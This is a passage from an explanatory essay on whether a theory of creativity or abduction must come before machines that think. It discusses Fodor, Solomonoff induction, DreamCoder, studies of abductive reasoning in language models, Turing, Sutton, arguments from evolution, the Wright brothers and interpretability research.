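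How much a thought matters depends on what else you think. Learning that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins your plan if you meant to sail to Chicago, but makes no difference if you meant to drive. The thought has the same parts in both cases, so Fodor concluded that its parts alone could not determine how much it complicates a plan.

In science the connections can be very roundabout. In an example from Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), physicists revise their understanding of radioactive decay, which changes the dates of cave paintings and so how old we think art is, and that might affect how we define art. Nobody could have written a rule in advance connecting atomic physics to the definition of art. Fodor thought no known theory was likely to solve this problem, and advised his colleagues to do nothing about abduction until someone had a good idea.

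Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply to the argument that computation could never be sensitive to context, even in principle. They point out that a thing can have very different effects in different places without itself changing. Adding a gram of mass to the Moon does almost nothing, but adding a gram to a star on the brink of collapse could make it collapse. In the same way, a computer that has both the weather forecast and the travel plan can work out how the forecast affects the plan. Pinker says more bluntly that even the stupidest reasoning system would check the wind before sailing. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, also doubts that computation is local in Fodor's sense, because what a symbol does depends on the rules of the whole system it belongs to.

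The other argument, which is much harder to dismiss, is about time. Anything a person knows might be relevant to anything else they know. For example, a cold day can remind someone of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony because it was cold when they first heard it. A machine that checked every item in its memory before each decision would be far too slow, and people don't seem to work that way. Ludwig and Schneider treat this as an open empirical problem, not as proof that computers must fail.

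Pinker answers that computers need not go through everything each time. A search engine builds an index in advance, so it can pick out the relevant pages among billions without rereading them. He also describes networks in which each unit stands for a possible belief, strengthens beliefs that fit with it and weakens those that don't. One such network interprets a line drawing of a cube. Every corner of the drawing is ambiguous, but the units settle on one consistent shape without a central process checking the whole drawing. Modern language models go further, using ordinary computation that is highly sensitive to context. At each layer, a typical model calculates how strongly each word in its text should affect the words that follow, so the numbers representing "bank" differ between sentences about rivers and sentences about loans.

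Pinker also thinks Fodor overestimated how well people reason. Fodor's best examples came from science, where thousands of researchers worked for centuries and historians mostly left out the false starts. A person reasoning alone relies on rules of thumb and often gets things wrong. Fodor had replied that choosing the right rule of thumb itself requires abduction. For example, if Jones advises you to invest in potatoes, how far to trust Jones depends on everything you believe about Jones. Pinker answered that people do not choose reliably, and gave the dot-com bubble as an example.

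This is a good defence of computational psychology, but it helps less with building a thinking machine. Such a machine has to be able to do science, which includes thinking of new explanations. A community tested Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, but only after one person had thought of it.

### Larson's missing theory

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that early AI programs relied on deduction and that machine learning relies on induction, whereas common sense depends on abduction. According to William Dembski's summary in Mind Matters, *No AI Overlords?* (2021), the book's central claim is that no combination of deduction and induction can reproduce abduction, so general intelligence needs something that nobody has yet invented. Larson complains in chapter 18 that the mythology around AI discourages the "invention or discovery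 of a workable theory of general intelligence".

Researchers tried to program abduction in the 1980s and 1990s. In abductive logic programming, a programmer writes rules such as "flu causes fever" and "malaria causes fever", and a list of permitted guesses. Given a fever, the program works backwards to flu and malaria. It cannot return a disease that is not on the list. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson said these systems were reformulations of logic programming, "which is a variant of deduction".

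He is right about those systems, but his general argument moves too quickly from the form of an inference to the machinery that produces it. A computer follows fixed rules at every step, but the program as a whole need not be performing deduction. A program that prints random guesses, for example, doesn't deduce them. Similarly, a network trained on examples might come to produce explanatory guesses, even if you call its training induction. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and some of the evidence from 2021 is out of date. Mind Matters (2023) attributes Alexa's failure to understand what people ask it to a lack of abduction, but language models now handle ordinary questions far better than Alexa did then.

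### A missing hypothesis stays missing

Deutsch's complaint about Bayesian updating, that it only adjusts the probabilities of ideas somebody has already had, is easy to check with an example. Suppose a machine has printed the numbers 1 and 2, and you are considering three rules for what comes next:

- **Doubling:** each number is twice the one before.
- **Growing steps:** the machine adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on.
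- **Random:** it picks any whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely.

You start by giving each rule a probability of one third. When a new number arrives, you multiply each rule's probability by the chance that rule gave to the number, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D:

P(H given D) = P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ P(D)

The next number is 4. Doubling and growing steps both predicted it with certainty, while the random hypothesis gave it a 1 in 100 chance. The products are 100/300, 100/300 and 1/300, so the rescaled probabilities are 100/201, 100/201 and 1/201. The machine then prints 8, 16 and 31.

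| After the machine prints | Doubling | Growing steps | Random | A rule not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.75% | 49.75% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 16 | 99.9999% | 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

After 31, you would be certain that the numbers are random, but they follow a rule from geometry. Mark some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside. As long as no three lines cross at the same place, one point gives 1 region, two give 2, and the next four counts are 4, 8, 16 and 31. This rule predicted every number correctly, but its probability started at zero because it wasn't on the list, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The next two counts are 57 and 99, and you would still be certain that the numbers are random. Then comes 163, which has probability zero under all three rules, and the calculation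 breaks down because it requires dividing zero by zero.

A careful statistician might set aside some probability for "none of these hypotheses". That would be a useful warning, but "none of these" doesn't predict any particular result, so it isn't obvious how to update its probability. Similarly, astronomers who couldn't explain Mercury's orbit could conclude that something was wrong with their list of explanations, but somebody still had to think of general relativity.

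### Putting every program on the list

Solomonoff induction, the scheme that a LessWrong commenter accused Deutsch of ignoring, offers a formal way round this. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s. It puts every possible computer program on the list, as follows:

1. Write each program as a string of binary digits, or bits, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another.
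2. Give a program of length *L* bits a starting weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Run all the programs and discard those whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict the next item by adding up the weights of the surviving programs that predict each possibility.

The circle rule is now on the list from the beginning. If its program is 20 bits longer than the doubling program, it starts out about a million times less likely, but the 31 rules out doubling. A program for "double every time, except that the sixth number is 31" also survives. To match the next numbers, 57 and 99, it needs two more exceptions. Each exception makes the program longer, while the circle program stays the same length. Solomonoff also proved that if the data come from a source a computer could simulate, the predictions eventually become very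 good.

Solomonoff's scheme, like generating hypotheses at random, takes too much computation. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>, strings of 100 bits, and 100 bits holds only about a dozen letters of plain text. A computer checking a billion strings every second would need about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. That estimate assumes each check is quick, but some programs run forever without printing anything. Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs, so no computer can carry out Solomonoff's scheme exactly.

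So it is easy to program a computer to generate new hypotheses, including ones its programmer never thought of. Larson and Fodor are right that something is missing, but the missing part is a way to find good hypotheses in time, which is Peirce's problem of economy again. This weakens the case for the necessity claim, because finding good hypotheses quickly is a skill, and a machine might acquire that skill without anyone having a theory of how it works.

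### Short programs and explanations that are hard to vary

Solomonoff's scheme gives more weight to shorter programs, but Deutsch doubts that simplicity is what makes an explanation good. He instead judges an explanation by whether it is hard to vary, meaning that you can't change its details and still explain what it is meant to explain.

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, describes Deutsch's favourite example. A Greek myth attributes the seasons to the goddess Demeter's periodic sadness. You could replace her with another god, or her sadness with anger, and predict the same winters. If the winters had come at other times, you could have adjusted her moods to match. The modern explanation depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis and the geometry of sunlight. You can adjust the tilt a little, but the geometry fixes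 nearly everything else. Deutsch rejects simplicity as a criterion for good explanations because "Demeter did it" is simple too.

A defender of short programs could reasonably reply that, although "Demeter did it" is short in English, a program that predicts temperatures would also have to specify when she is sad and how cold it gets. Including her name would only make that program longer, so Solomonoff's scheme would penalise the myth.

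The two criteria can still disagree when the data are narrow. If you had only the daily temperatures in Athens, a program that generated a yearly wave of temperatures would be much shorter than one that simulated a tilted planet going round the Sun. The wave predicts the temperatures but doesn't explain them. If you added temperatures and day lengths from around the world, you would need separate waves for many places, and the simulation would become the shorter program. With enough varied data, a preference for short programs may well favour the explanation Deutsch would choose, though nothing guarantees it.

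Deutsch's criterion is also much less exact. Elton points out that with enough additions and subtractions you can turn any explanation into any other, so you have to decide which changes count. He suggests measuring how many different models in a given class make the same predictions, but knows of no easy way to calculate this for a neural network. He treats explanations and predictive models as the same kind of thing, which makes them easier to measure but sets aside the difference between them that Deutsch cares about most.

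If someone made the hard-to-vary criterion exact, programmers could use it to score explanations. That would be awkward for Deutsch, who argues that no fixed standard could guide a program to new ideas. He could answer that people have to judge afresh in each case how hard an explanation is to vary. Even then, the criterion would only help people choose between explanations they already had, not tell them where to look for a new one.

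### How DreamCoder narrowed the search

Some researchers have built systems that learn which hypotheses to consider. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian Program Learning, a system that represented a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the system picked out another example of it from 20 candidates with an error rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. But the researchers had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, which ruled out most of the hypotheses the system would otherwise have had to search.

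DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, built more of its own concepts. It started with a small programming language and a collection of problems, each consisting of examples of inputs and the correct outputs. It then repeated this cycle:

1. **Search.** A neural network looked at the examples in a problem and estimated which pieces of the language were likely to be useful. DreamCoder tried programs in roughly the order this suggested and kept those that reproduced the examples.
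2. **Build a library.** It compared the programs it had found and looked for fragments that kept recurring. If giving a fragment a name made the library and the programs shorter overall, it added the fragment to the language as a new command.
3. **Practise.** It assembled random programs from the enlarged language and ran them to make new problems whose solutions it already knew. It trained the neural network on these, along with the real problems it had solved.

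A larger library adds options at each step, but it can shrink the search by shortening the solution. If a language has 10 commands and a solution needs 32 of them in a row, there are 10<sup>32</sup> possible sequences. If the library grows to 25 commands and the solution now takes only five, there are fewer than 10 million. DreamCoder did something like this when it learned to sort lists of numbers. It first learned a command for finding the largest number, used that to build one for finding the *n*th largest, and then needed only a short program to sort a list.

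The researchers also gave DreamCoder numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It began with arithmetic and general operations on lists, built commands for working with vectors, and after eight cycles had found programs for 93 per cent of the 60, including Newton's law of gravitation.

DreamCoder shows one way to narrow the search for hypotheses, contrary to the claim that nobody has any idea how. Its preference for shorter descriptions resembles Solomonoff's, but it changed its language as it learned, so an idea that was once far too long to find could become short. DreamCoder found the formula after people had already chosen masses and distances as the quantities to look at and supplied data that fitted a known law. Newton also had to guess that the same force might act on apples and the Moon.

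### Testing abduction in language models

Language models narrow the search differently. They train on a huge number of explanations that people thought worth writing down, so they tend to propose the kinds of hypotheses people have found useful. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use them to suggest changes to computer programs. Training on human explanations gives a machine something like the power of guessing right that Peirce described, but it might also lead the machine to overlook the kinds of hypotheses people rarely consider.

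In 2025, Yunxin Sun and Abulhair Saparov tested whether language models prefer simple explanations. They invented small worlds with made-up categories and properties, so that the models could not recall the explanations from their training text. They gave the models an incomplete description of each world and some observations, then asked for hypotheses that would explain the observations. The models did well in simple worlds but often failed to find good hypotheses in more complicated ones, and extra training that rewarded correct answers did not solve the problem.

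Marking against a single correct answer can miss other reasonable hypotheses. In 2025, Kaiyu He and colleagues instead checked whether each hypothesis fitted the observations and whether it made predictions about new cases, and measured how much a model's hypotheses differed from one another. They applied these tests to more than 50,000 hypotheses from nine language models on 1,500 problems, and found differences between models that a single answer key would have hidden. They did not test whether any hypothesis was an explanation in Deutsch's sense, since a rule can fit old cases and predict new ones without explaining either.

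Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues found a more specific weakness in language models the same year, using a test that psychologists devised for children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule, it takes either any single blicket or two together. The models were good at discovering the one-blicket rule but often missed the two-blicket rule, even when the evidence for it was just as strong. Adults make the same mistake, so the models may have picked it up from human writing.

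All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. But GX-Chen and colleagues found a way to reduce the error without building a better model. They had the model list many possible rules, then eliminated the ones that conflicted with the evidence. Apparently the models could often come up with the right hypothesis but did not consider it unprompted. Blickets have few enough possible rules that a long list will probably include the right one, but nobody could have expected that of a list of explanations for Mercury's orbit in 1859.

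## The reply that learning and evolution need no such theory

If finding good hypotheses is a skill, a machine might acquire it even if no one can explain it. Natural selection produced human thought without any theory of how it works, so people who say that engineers need such a theory must explain why engineers need one when evolution didn't.

### Competence without comprehension

In 1868 R. B. MacKenzie, one of Darwin's early critics, found it absurd that on Darwin's theory one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how, with "Absolute Ignorance" taking the place of wisdom. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that MacKenzie had described the idea vividly and that the idea was right.

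A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for the chick. That is a good reason to do it, but the chick doesn't know the reason, and no designer had it in mind. Dennett saw the same pattern in computing. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who understood arithmetic. Turing realised that the work didn't require this understanding. A machine can add perfectly by following simple rules about symbols, without understanding numbers. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension".

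Only the first of these inversions bears directly on the necessity claim, because MacKenzie was talking about a maker that doesn't understand what it makes. An adding machine works without understanding arithmetic, but its designer normally understands arithmetic very well.

Dennett thought comprehension was real and that machines might one day have it. He argued that as a machine becomes more competent, the claim that it comprehends nothing becomes less convincing. Living cells consist of parts that aren't alive, and he saw no reason why comprehension couldn't consist of parts that don't comprehend. This puts him at odds with Deutsch, who denies that creativity comes in degrees. If Deutsch is right, selection and training, which both accumulate small improvements, could produce creativity only by accident, while improving something else.

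### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) wanted to avoid writing a mind by hand. He calculated that sixty people, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

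Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the design as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. But he expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it, instead of waiting for a random one.

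Turing's experimenter has no theory of thought, but that advantage comes from having some idea of why one machine learns better than another. So his proposal supports the claim that understanding helps, but gives no reason to think that a full theory must come first.

Turing also explained how a machine that follows fixed rules can change. Its rules for learning stay the same, while the rules it learns are temporary. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. In a neural network, the weights change, which is why the teacher may know so little about what is going on inside. Even a small program can be hard to work out from its behaviour. Turing had one on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

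Turing had also taught one child machine a few things, though by a method too unorthodox for him to call it a success. He saw that rewards and punishments alone would be a very slow way to teach, because the pupil can't receive more information than those signals carry. Picking out one possibility from a million takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers, and a poem has far more than a million possible wordings. He therefore wanted the teacher to have a language as well.

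Companies now train language models in roughly this way, first on text and then with rewards. But Turing wrongly assumed that a machine would need about as much teaching as a child. A child may have heard about 100 million words by age 13, while large language models train on trillions.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. You can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others, but you probably can't say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they're falling. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help anyone ride.

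This is a serious obstacle for programmers who write rules by hand, because the expert they interview may not know the rules. In 2014 the economist David Autor named it Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had taken over so much bookkeeping but so little cooking and cleaning.

Learning from examples avoids the obstacle, because experts only have to show what they can do. People who can't explain how they recognise cats can still sort photographs into cats and other things, and training can then find a procedure that nobody could state.

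Creating explanations looks like a skill of this kind, since scientists do it without being able to say how. They have also published millions of examples. But these examples are less complete than a photograph labelled "cat", which contains everything the network needs. A scientific paper usually leaves out most of the failed guesses that came before the good one, so a network trained on papers gets little information about how scientists reached their conclusions. Companies can let a model find its own method and reward it for correct answers, but then someone has to be able to recognise a correct answer. Deutsch would point out that this is easy for sums but hard for explanations.

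Polanyi himself did not expect machines to get round his point. According to surviving notes of a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, he argued that nobody could fully specify a mind. Turing replied that the fact that nobody had specified one yet did not show that nobody could.

### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, throughout seventy years of AI research, building researchers' own knowledge into programs helped at first but later held back progress. In his account, general methods that could use more and more computing power eventually did better.

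Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, teams using statistical methods beat teams that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features with trained networks.

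Sutton concluded that building "how we think we think" into a machine doesn't work in the long run. He favored search and learning, the two methods that seemed to him to improve without limit as computers get faster. If he is right, a theory of how humans think could hinder an engineer, who would be tempted to build it in.

In all four of his examples, though, people can score the results. A program wins or loses a game, and a transcript is right or wrong. The examples show that people can build a machine to do a task without knowing how to do it themselves, provided they can score the results. They are weaker evidence about explanations, which nobody can reliably score.

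The essay also ends with a passage that Deutsch could agree with. Sutton wrote that we should build in only the methods for discovering things, and that building in our own discoveries "makes it harder to see how the discovering process can be done". So he too thought that somebody has to find the right method of discovery. But he expected researchers to find a fairly simple and general one by experiment, and he did not ask for a philosophical theory first.

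Many people took the essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton expressed doubts about them in *Richard Sutton*, a later podcast interview with Patel. Language models use huge amounts of computing power, as he recommends, but they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge, which he had warned against. He thinks they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. If something unexpected happens in a conversation, the model doesn't adjust to expect it next time. Sutton also says that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say.

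Patel asked why companies couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that it always had been in practice. He made an exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He and David Silver have proposed agents that improve solely through action and feedback, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

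Sutton and Deutsch still disagree about how a machine should learn and what is missing. Sutton objects to what language models learn from and would replace it with a stream of experience and rewards, which Deutsch considers deeply harmful to a creative mind. Sutton also thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, whereas Deutsch thinks a squirrel lacks the essential part, the ability to create new knowledge.

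### How lucky was evolution?

Philosophers such as David Chalmers have argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without planning to, human engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In both cases, everyone who can ask how likely it was lives on a planet where it happened, so the fact that it happened here may not tell us which case we are in. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that our evidence comes only from places where someone exists to collect it.

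Whether the objection works depends on an unsettled question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but on tails only 1 person in 100 is. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Another approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage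 exactly, so heads and tails are equally likely.

If you accept the Self-Indication Assumption, the objection largely disappears, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily has vastly more people in it. But the assumption would also outweigh almost any evidence, which many people will find hard to accept. Even if biologists found evidence making hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who relied on the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution.

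Without that assumption, it makes sense to look at evolutionary outcomes that our existence didn't depend on. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal isn't extraordinarily hard. All these animals could still share some early stroke of luck, such as having neurons at all.

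If evolution had to get past several hard steps, we can also estimate how many there were from the time the Earth has left. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick several locks, where we only hear from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, all the hard locks appear to take about the same time, even if one would normally take a million years. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the gap between hard locks. In the same way, the time the Earth has left should be about as long as the gap between evolution's hard steps.

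The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Humans appeared roughly 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period. If intelligence required seven hard steps, only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 per cent, of the planets that ever produced it would have done so this early. With 100 steps, the figure would be about 2 in 10 billion. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them came in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

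They conclude that selection effects do not cripple the evolution argument, and their evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. But it helps least with the step to human creativity, which matters most to Deutsch. He doesn't count crows' cleverness as thinking, and no other living species has reached the human level. If even one step after the human and chimpanzee lines split was very hard, creativity could have been a fluke.

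Even if evolution produced the human mind by a fluke, that would show that a mind can arise without a theory. But an engineer needs a method that works in a reasonable time, and a fluke on one planet doesn't provide one.

### The cost of doing it again

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, engineers could in principle run it again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation that would take. They started with about 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in all living insects, increased that to 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for other animals, and imagined simulating a billion years of neural activity in one year. This would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail each neuron needs. Over a year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, the total would be between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. In 2020,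 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made her own estimate as part of a forecast of AI progress. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the computation used to train Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025.

| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Repeating evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's low end | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Repeating evolution, Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Repeating evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's high end | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
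| Training Grok 4, Epoch AI | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The low end looks a thousand times too low. The least demanding neurons that Shulman and Bostrom describe need about one operation per second each, which gives a total of about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>, close to Cotra's figure. On her estimate, repeating evolution would take about 200 trillion times as much computation as training Grok 4. Training runs in 2026 may have been several times larger, but that makes little difference. Even if companies kept increasing their largest runs fourfold every year, they would need about 24 years to reach her estimate.

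Engineers could avoid a lot of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Evolution also wasn't directed at intelligence, which uses energy and often doesn't increase fitness. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or even 10<sup>25</sup>, and had no good way to choose between these figures.

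Much of the saving would come from selecting directly for intelligence, which requires a test for it. Deutsch's complaint that nobody has a test for half-built creativity therefore matters here. Evolution produced intelligence without such a test, but it took an enormous amount of time.

Language models take a shortcut by learning from what people have written. Dennett called language one of the great "cranes" of evolution because it lets individuals pick up abilities that others developed, without repeating the trial and error. A model trained on human writing gets some of the same benefit. But the argument from evolution is less relevant to such a model, because the model isn't doing what evolution did. Whether the shortcut leads to a thinking machine depends on what these models can eventually do.

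### What Deutsch concedes about evolving a mind

In his 2019 chapter, Deutsch objects to evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world mainly because of the suffering involved. He says that if the experiment succeeded, it would be "the most immoral" in history.

If the experiment might succeed, as Deutsch concedes, then a theory of creativity isn't strictly necessary for producing an AGI. He can still claim that nobody could produce one ethically without such a theory. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what people should do, and those who disagree with his ethics or don't care could still run the experiment.

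He could answer that evolving something isn't the same as building it. But then the necessity claim would be partly true by definition, and we could no longer infer from it whether thinking machines will exist before the theory does.

Deutsch also doesn't know how to keep the evolved minds from getting stuck in a static culture, as he thinks our ancestors did for hundreds of thousands of years. An experimenter might then see only programs copying one another, conclude that they weren't creative and switch them off. Evolving creative programs would still be possible, but the experimenter could easily fail to recognize them.

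### Steam engines, wings and reactors

Both sides often draw on the history of technology, but inventors who built without a theory differed greatly in how much they knew. Newcomen had no theory of heat when he built his engine, but he used the fact, established by natural philosophers in the previous century, that the atmosphere presses on everything with considerable force. His engine filled a cylinder with steam and cooled it with a spray of water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. Denis Papin had already demonstrated the principle with a small cylinder in 1690.

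Later engineers improved the engine by experiment. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency by changing one part at a time on a test engine and recording the results. Carnot developed his theory half a century later by thinking about existing engines.

In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the study of minds to go the same way. He found it strange that anybody had hoped to understand minds before knowing much more about machines. But in the first published version, he also agreed that if people can't explain creativity, they can't mechanise it, though he denied that it would stay unexplained. He also described the General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s that could solve problems its programmers couldn't. They specified what kinds of things to try and how to test whether the program was getting closer to a solution,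 and the program then searched for what worked.

Flight is another favourite example. Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and that animals show the same about intelligence. The Wright brothers certainly learned from birds, but they also needed numbers. Engineers of the time calculated lift with a formula:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed<sup>2</sup> × a number for the wing's shape and angle

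The usual value of *k*, which went back to Smeaton's work on windmills, was 0.005 in the units the Wrights used. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than the formula predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 model wings and found that *k* was about 0.0033, so the old value had overstated lift by half. They designed their next glider from their own measurements, and it flew well.

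The Wrights did not have a theory of why a wing produces lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky worked out the mathematics between 1902 and 1906, and aircraft designers took years to make use of it. The Wrights needed good measurements and a rule for judging whether one wing was better than another.

Nuclear reactors are the best example in Deutsch's favour. Enrico Fermi's team stacked tonnes of very pure graphite and uranium in a careful pattern, which nobody would have done without a theory of neutrons. Yet about two billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon formed a natural reactor that sustained a chain reaction for hundreds of thousands of years. So even if something has arisen naturally, people may not be able to make it without understanding it.

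Engineers at AI companies are in something like the Wrights' position. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 ÷ *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of word fragments in the training text, and the error measures how badly the model predicts text. Doubling the number of weights cuts the middle term by about a fifth. Like the Wrights' value for *k*, these numbers came from measurement, not from a theory of language or thought.

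The formula lets engineers predict how well a larger model will predict text before they pay for it, but not whether the model will be better at creating explanations. The Wrights knew they needed lift. Nobody is sure what the equivalent of lift is for a thinking machine, and if progress in predicting text or solving problems is not a good enough guide, the reactor may be a better comparison than the Wrights' aeroplane.

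### What researchers have found inside trained models

People who build something without understanding it can sometimes understand it later. The clearest successes of interpretability involve small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 112 plus 1 makes 0. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry, a method it had learned in training without anyone programming it in.

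Large models are much harder to understand. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, whose units often correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how the units affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas before answering Austin. To check this, they swapped the Texas units for California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

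The model also planned its rhymes when it wrote verse, choosing a word such as "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to get the last digit exactly. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own procedure can therefore be wrong, and so can a person's, as Polanyi might have expected.

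The method gave the Anthropic researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and researchers could need hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. The same month, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a related technique was worse than simpler ones at detecting harmful requests, and they cut back their work on it.

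In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues reported a pattern in the internal numbers of three open models that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Limiting the drift made some harmful replies less common. This helps control a model, but it doesn't explain how the model works out what to say.

People can sometimes learn from what they find inside a model. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas about chess from AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. They showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions involving those ideas. AlphaZero had been playing at a superhuman level since 2017.

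These studies count against any general rule that makers must understand an ability before they can give it to a machine. The makers of Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't know how it planned a rhyme until they studied it, and they still don't know how it does most other things. A defender of the necessity claim can reply that planning a rhyme isn't creating an explanation, and researchers have yet to trace how a large model comes up with a good new hypothesis. If they did, the theory Deutsch wants might come from studying a machine that already works.

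### What AI researchers expect

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They answered before the models of late 2025 and 2026 came out, and some may have changed their minds since.

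Someone can hold this view and still expect AGI. In a larger survey from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

Neither survey asked whether a theory of how knowledge is created has to come first. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough might agree with Deutsch, or might expect researchers to discover a better training method through trial and error. The last big change of that kind was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 because it translated sentences better and trained faster, and they had no theory of thought to guide them.

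## Arguments that learning cannot replace understanding

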